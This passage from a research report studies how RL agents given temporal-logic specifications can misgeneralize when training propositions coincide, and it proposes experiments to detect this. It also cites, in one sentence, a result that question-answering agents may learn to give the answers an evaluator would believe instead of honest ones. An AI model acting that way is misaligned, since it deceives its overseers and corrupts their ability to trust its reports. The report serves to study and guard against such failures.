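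Designs differ in how much the agent has to learn in training. LTL2Action's agent has to learn all the logical operators from rewards. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* trains an agent that has to learn "and", "or" and "not" but no temporal operators. Skill Machines use fixed rules for "and", "or" and "not" as well. With GenZ-LTL's observation reduction, the policy doesn't have to learn which object a symbol refers to.

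### Two propositions that always coincide

Suppose the coin lies exactly at the exit in every training level. Then "coin" and "exit" are either both true or both false in every state the agent can reach, so the agent can't learn from its rewards which symbol is which, however many formulas it trains on. This argument is original to this report, although it resembles Friedl and colleagues' lemma about ambiguous training environments.

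Let φ′ be the copy of a formula φ with "coin" and "exit" exchanged, so that F coin becomes F exit.

1. Exchanging the two names in both a formula and a trace never changes whether the trace satisfies the formula, because the names are arbitrary.
2. Exchanging them in a training trace leaves the trace as it was, because the two propositions are always true together.
3. A training trace therefore satisfies φ exactly when it satisfies φ′.
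4. The agent earns +1 once every possible continuation satisfies the formula, and −1 once none does. Exchanging the names turns the set of all continuations into itself, so φ and φ′ also give the same reward at every step.

Given a policy that is optimal for every formula, we can construct a second policy that responds to φ as the first responds to φ′. In training, the second policy gets as much reward as the first on every formula. But in a level where the coin and the exit are apart, the second policy goes to the exit when the formula is F coin.

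The table shows five formulas that earn identical rewards on every training trajectory. In a new level, they are five different tasks.

| Formula | Training: agent reaches both together | New level: agent reaches the exit first | New level: agent reaches the coin first |
|---|---|---|---|
| F coin | Satisfied | Still open | Satisfied |
| F exit | Satisfied | Satisfied | Still open |
| ¬exit U coin | Satisfied | Violated | Satisfied |
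| ¬coin U exit | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated |
| F(coin ∧ exit) | Satisfied | Still open | Still open |

Adding training formulas that distinguish the coin from the exit doesn't help. F(coin ∧ ¬exit) requires the agent to reach a coin away from the exit, but no reachable training state satisfies this condition, so the agent never receives a positive reward for the formula.

The argument requires the propositions to coincide in every state the agent can reach, not just those it usually visits. If some levels contain a second coin in a side room, a formula such as F key might lead the agent past that coin, and the rewards would then distinguish the symbols. Varied formulas can help indirectly in this way, but only if the environment already contains states where the propositions differ.

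A few separating levels may not be enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that when training accepts slightly imperfect policies, it can accept one that fails only in rare levels. The share of separating levels must be large enough that misreading a symbol loses more reward than training allows.

LetterWorld and standard ZoneEnv don't test for this failure. In LetterWorld, no two of the twelve letters share a square, so every layout separates all 66 pairs of letters. The coloured zones in ZoneEnv don't overlap either. High success rates in these environments therefore provide no evidence about what agents do when propositions coincide in training.

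The same problem arises when only one of the two features has a name. If the vocabulary includes "coin" but has no word for the right-hand end of the level, the agent can still learn to treat "coin" as an instruction to go right. With learned labels, "the agent has reached the coin" and "the detector reports a coin" also coincide whenever the detector makes no errors in training. Friedl and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that answer questions. If the evaluator is always right in training but wrong in some other situation, a training method that doesn't discriminate between capable agents may produce an agent that gives the answers the evaluator would believe, whether or not they are honest.

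### Propositions that always occur in the same order

Propositions can also be ambiguous when they are true at different times. In an example from *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), an agent can reach an office only after it has visited the coffee location. A method that learns the smallest reward machine consistent with the recorded traces would leave out the coffee, because every trace that reaches the office already includes it. One remedy is to add traces that the environment can't produce and treat them as negative examples. Detection errors can also help, because they break the strict order of coffee before office in the recorded traces.

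An agent that receives F(coffee ∧ F office) has a monitor that requires coffee in any building. But in the training building, this formula earns the same rewards as F office, so a policy that takes the whole formula as input might learn to treat the two alike. It might then skip the coffee in a building with a direct door to the office. A policy that receives one subgoal at a time is less likely to make this mistake. Its first subgoal, "reach coffee", earns different rewards from "reach office" because the agent reaches the two places at different times.

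### What correct labels reveal at test time

If an agent treats "coin" as "exit" and is given the formula F coin in a new level with the coin halfway along, it jumps over the coin and stops at the exit. This produces the trace ∅, ∅, {exit}. The monitor's record is still F coin, which correctly shows that the task is incomplete.

Besides showing that the task is incomplete, the labels show that the set {exit} is new, because "exit" was never true without "coin" in training. A simple program could compare each set of true propositions with those that occurred in training and stop the agent at the first new set. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite related methods by Trinh and colleagues that detect an unfamiliar situation and let the agent ask an expert what to do, at a penalty.

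However, a correct record doesn't make the policy act correctly. The policy still receives F coin, which it has learned to carry out by going to the exit. Training episodes always ended there, so the agent never practised leaving the exit to look for a coin. Further training in the new level could correct this behaviour, because the correct labels would produce the right rewards, but this would no longer be zero-shot execution.

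For ¬exit U coin ("stay off the exit until you reach the coin"), the first label that reveals the misunderstanding is {exit}, and the agent has already violated the formula when that label appears.

### Connecting a symbol to an object by design

When two propositions are always true together in training, rewards can't distinguish them, but the agent's design can favour the right interpretation. If a program marks the target's square, as GenZ-LTL's observation reduction does in LetterWorld, an agent that has practised reaching keys, gems and doors in varied places has learned to go to whichever square is marked. That skill should carry over to a coin away from the exit, even if the agent has never encountered a coin there. Varied formulas help here because they teach a rule that applies to every symbol.

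A monitor needs labels only for the square where the agent stands, but the program also needs labels for which propositions would be true on distant squares. With one-hot codes, only the rewards connect the symbol "coin" to the coin's picture.

### When a learned "not" generalizes

A similar question for designs that learn their operators is whether "not", learned on some objects, works on others. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, trained an agent to find objects in a simulated room. Each trial had two objects and an English instruction, such as "find a box" or "find not a box". The agent practised positive instructions with every object but negated instructions with only some.

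The agent followed negated instructions for the remaining objects correctly 40% of the time after training on 6 negated words, 60% after 40 and 78% after 100. With 6 words, it did worse than chance, although it followed its training instructions perfectly. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a name for the other training objects, instead of learning "not" as a separate operation.

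In *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020) looked for conditions under which fewer examples are enough. Their agent combines a monitor with a neural policy that receives one simple task at a time: reach an object, reach something other than that object, or reach either of two objects. They trained it with 6 or 20 objects in a Minecraft-like grid and tested it with objects it had not seen. The instructions included pictures of the objects, so the agent could match an unfamiliar object's picture to the object on the map.

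The negation test is a good way to check whether an agent follows its instructions. Each map contains two objects, one that earns a reward and one that incurs a penalty. A "reliable" instruction points to the rewarded object and a "deceptive" one to the penalized object. An agent that follows instructions should earn much more with the reliable ones, while an agent that ignores them should earn the same with both.

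The table shows results for "something other than this object" with unseen objects. Each cell gives the average reward with reliable instructions, then with deceptive ones. A random walker scores 1.

| Image network | Trained on 6 objects | Trained on 20 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network for Atari games | 3.82, 3.81 | 3.94, 3.97 |
| ResNet, a larger standard network | 3.52, 3.49 | 3.09, 1.26 |
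| Network matched to the grid | 2.20, 0.44 | 4.40, 0.14 |

The Atari network got almost four times as much reward as a random walker but did not follow the instruction. León and colleagues point out that an agent can beat a random walker just by reaching all the objects quickly. The matched network got less reward after training on 6 objects but was the only one of the three networks that followed the instruction.

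A matched network processes the image in blocks that line up with the grid's squares and outputs one set of features per square, which makes it easy for the network to treat each object separately. Even a matched network whose image-processing layers kept their random starting weights earned roughly twice as much with reliable instructions as with deceptive ones, which supports the view that the architecture matters. However, matching limits the method because the designer has to know the size of the squares in advance.

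León and colleagues also found that too much training can reverse the meaning of "not". They trained a ResNet on 20 objects until its performance stopped changing. Given negated instructions for unseen objects, it earned a reward of 1.18 when the instructions were reliable and 1.61 when they were deceptive, so it tended to do the opposite of what they specified. The version that did best on a separate set of objects earned 3.09 with reliable instructions and 1.26 with deceptive ones. The reversal did not occur with positive instructions. The researchers could not have detected the problem from the training reward alone, because the agent still did well on familiar objects.

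To teach an agent "either a or b", León and colleagues needed training maps with only one of the two objects as well as maps with both. In addition to more combinations of words, the agent needed an environment that varied enough to give it a reason to learn both options.

They also tested longer instructions about unseen objects. After training on 20 objects, the agent with the matched network earned 7.45 and took 33 steps per instruction, while the agent with the Atari network earned 2.99 in 21 steps. The Atari agent ignored its instructions, so its lower step count doesn't mean it performed better.

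These experiments show that an agent can learn a general "not" from few examples, but the results depend on the network and on when training stops. They also varied considerably between training runs. The matched network's 2.20 after training on 6 objects has a standard deviation of 1.30 over five runs. The experiments also don't establish that an agent can learn to avoid unseen objects, the main use of negation in reach-avoid subgoals, because "reach something other than wood" is a different task from "never touch wood".

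### How much of the task space training can cover

Agents rely less on generalization if they have already practised the inputs they will receive. LetterWorld has 12 × 11 = 132 subgoals of the form "reach one letter, avoid one other", which make 132³, or about 2.3 million, sequences of three. About 1.6 million remain if no subgoal may mention the letter the agent has just reached.

Suppose an agent trains for 15 million steps and each subgoal takes five steps. It completes 3 million subgoals, so a policy that receives one at a time practises each of the 132 subgoals about 23,000 times. A policy that receives sequences of three gets 1 million sequences. If these are drawn uniformly from all 2.3 million possible sequences, the policy sees about 35% of them. With sequences of five, it gets 600,000 of about 40 billion possible sequences.

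A policy that receives longer sequences can avoid being myopic, but it has to generalize to many combinations it has never practised.

Practising every subgoal isn't enough if the situations are too similar. An agent that reaches the coin 23,000 times, always at the exit, learns nothing about reaching coins elsewhere. Larger avoid sets also mean less practice at each subgoal. If the same training covered all 24,576 of LetterWorld's subgoals, the agent would get only about 120 attempts at each.

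### How small errors add up

If outcomes are independent, an agent that completes each subgoal 98% of the time will complete a task with ten subgoals about 82% of the time. To complete the whole task 95% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.5% per subgoal.

Subgoal outcomes usually depend on one another, so the agent's success rate on the whole sequence can differ from 82%. It will be higher if most failures come from a few difficult layouts, and lower if finishing one subgoal often leaves the agent badly placed for the next.

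Detection errors reduce success further. If each step has a 0.1% chance of a harmful label error, a 100-step episode has a probability of about 0.90 of containing none. If those errors are independent of the agent's other failures, its chance of actually completing ten subgoals falls from 0.82 to about 0.74.

A gradual decline in success on longer formulas therefore does not show that the agent has learned a wrong goal. In levels where the coin and the exit are apart, an agent that misreads "coin" should fail on most formulas that require the coin, even short ones, but do as well as usual on formulas that mention neither the coin nor the exit. Researchers could check for this by sorting failures by symbol as well as by length.

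### Could the policy ignore the formula?

A policy may ignore its formula if it can infer the task from the layout. Suppose a robot is given the formula F crate in 95% of training episodes in a grey room, and F vase in 95% of those in a white room. A policy that always fetches a crate in the grey room and a vase in the white one would succeed 95% of the time without using the formula. When the formula differs from the usual one for that room, the policy would competently do the wrong task.

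In the Taskable MDP that Vaezipoor and colleagues use for training, the probability of starting in state s with formula φ is μ(s)ξ(φ), where μ is the distribution over starting states and ξ is the distribution over formulas. The two draws are independent, so the agent cannot infer the formula from the starting layout.

Researchers can accidentally lose this independence, for example by discarding tasks that are impossible in a particular layout. A room without a crate would then never be paired with F crate, so the layout would partly reveal the task. Drawing tasks and layouts independently also doesn't separate propositions that always coincide. If the coin is at the exit in every level, it stays there whichever formula the agent receives.

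In robot policies that take camera images and English instructions, the instruction may have little influence on which object the robot approaches. The training data for these policies often pair each scene with only one task. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) tested such policies with a different, equally valid instruction in a familiar scene, and they mostly approached the object from the training task. The requested object could still be identified from the networks' internal activity, so finding the instruction inside a network is not enough to show that it controls behaviour.

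*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) argues that more data reduces such shortcuts only when it adds the relevant variation. For a specification-conditioned policy, the relevant variation is different formulas in the same layout. The formal language makes this variation easy to produce, because the labelling function provides a reward for every new combination.

### Could the formula itself be wrong?

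A policy that follows its formula perfectly will still do the wrong thing if the formula doesn't match what the person who wrote it wants, much like an agent with a wrongly specified reward.

Propositions that coincide in familiar levels can mislead the person writing a formula as well as the agent. Someone who wants the coin might write F exit, because reaching the exit in every familiar level means getting the coin. In a new level where the coin and exit are apart, an agent that follows this formula correctly will leave the coin behind. Writing F(coin ∧ exit) instead makes the task impossible in that level. The monitor can't detect either mistake, because it checks the trace only against the formula, not against what the writer intended.

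An explicit formula makes such mistakes easier to find before the agent acts. Its author can test it on sample traces, including ones in which the coin and the exit are apart, and software can search for surprising traces that satisfy it. A goal that exists only in a policy's weights can't be checked this way. Even with a formula, though, the author still has to recognize undesirable traces, and a trace omits anything the vocabulary doesn't name.

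### Conditions for correct generalization

For a specification to determine the agent's goal in a new situation, the following conditions should hold:

- The formula matches the author's intention on every trace that could occur there.
- The labels remain correct, including for objects that look different from those in training.
- The agent chooses subgoals that are possible and leave the rest of the task possible.
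- The agent has practised each subgoal it will receive, or has learned symbols and operators that generalize to it.
- Training separated each proposition from the others, and from features such as position, often enough for a wrong interpretation to cost reward. Otherwise, the design has to connect each symbol to the right object.
- The formula varied independently of the layout in training.

A correct monitor is also necessary, but progression and automaton construction already provide one.

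Researchers can check several of these conditions before deploying the agent. For instance, they can count how often each pair of propositions differs in the training levels and give the agent different formulas in the same layout. Meeting the conditions removes the main ways a policy could score well in training while pursuing a goal other than the one in its formula, though a network may still fail to learn from adequate training.

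### An experiment that separates paired propositions

One could test the effect of an explicit specification directly by training agents on a grid with 12 kinds of object, including coins and exits. The coin and the exit would share a square in most training levels and be apart in the rest. The share of levels in which they are apart would be 0%, 1% or 10%. At each setting, researchers would train three agents for the same number of steps:

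- an agent without a specification, rewarded for reaching the coin;
- an agent that receives formulas with one-hot symbols;
- an agent that also receives an observation in which a program marks the target.

In the test levels, the coin and the exit would always be apart. Each agent that takes a formula would attempt every layout twice, once with F coin and once with F exit. The effect of the formula is then

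E = P(coin first, given F coin) − P(coin first, given F exit).

E is 1 if the agent always goes to the object named in the formula, 0 if the formula makes no difference, and −1 if it has swapped the two symbols. The share of levels in which the agent without a specification reaches the coin first would show which goal it had learned.

For the agent with one-hot symbols, the argument about coinciding propositions implies that E averages 0 over many training runs if the coin and the exit are never apart in training. This assumes that "coin" and "exit" play the same roles equally often in the training formulas, and that the network's starting weights don't favour either symbol. Training is then just as likely to produce a given policy as its copy with the symbols exchanged, and exchanging the symbols reverses the sign of E. A single run could still give any value from −1 to 1.

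The agent with marked targets should have an E close to 1 even in this case, as long as the other ten objects appear in varied places. The results with 1% and 10% of levels separated would show whether training on many formulas reduces the number of separating levels an agent needs, which the argument above doesn't settle.

A brief search found no published experiment that separates paired propositions at test time for agents that take a formal specification as input. The closest experiment without a specification is the maze test by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line.

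*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) describes a similar test with English instructions on a real robot arm. In training, a banana and a watermelon each appeared only with a particular camera viewpoint and background. At test time, both fruits were on the table, and the instruction asked for a fruit in a scene where that fruit had not appeared during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also mention work by Starace (2023), which uses natural-language task descriptions to make agents more likely to learn the intended goal.
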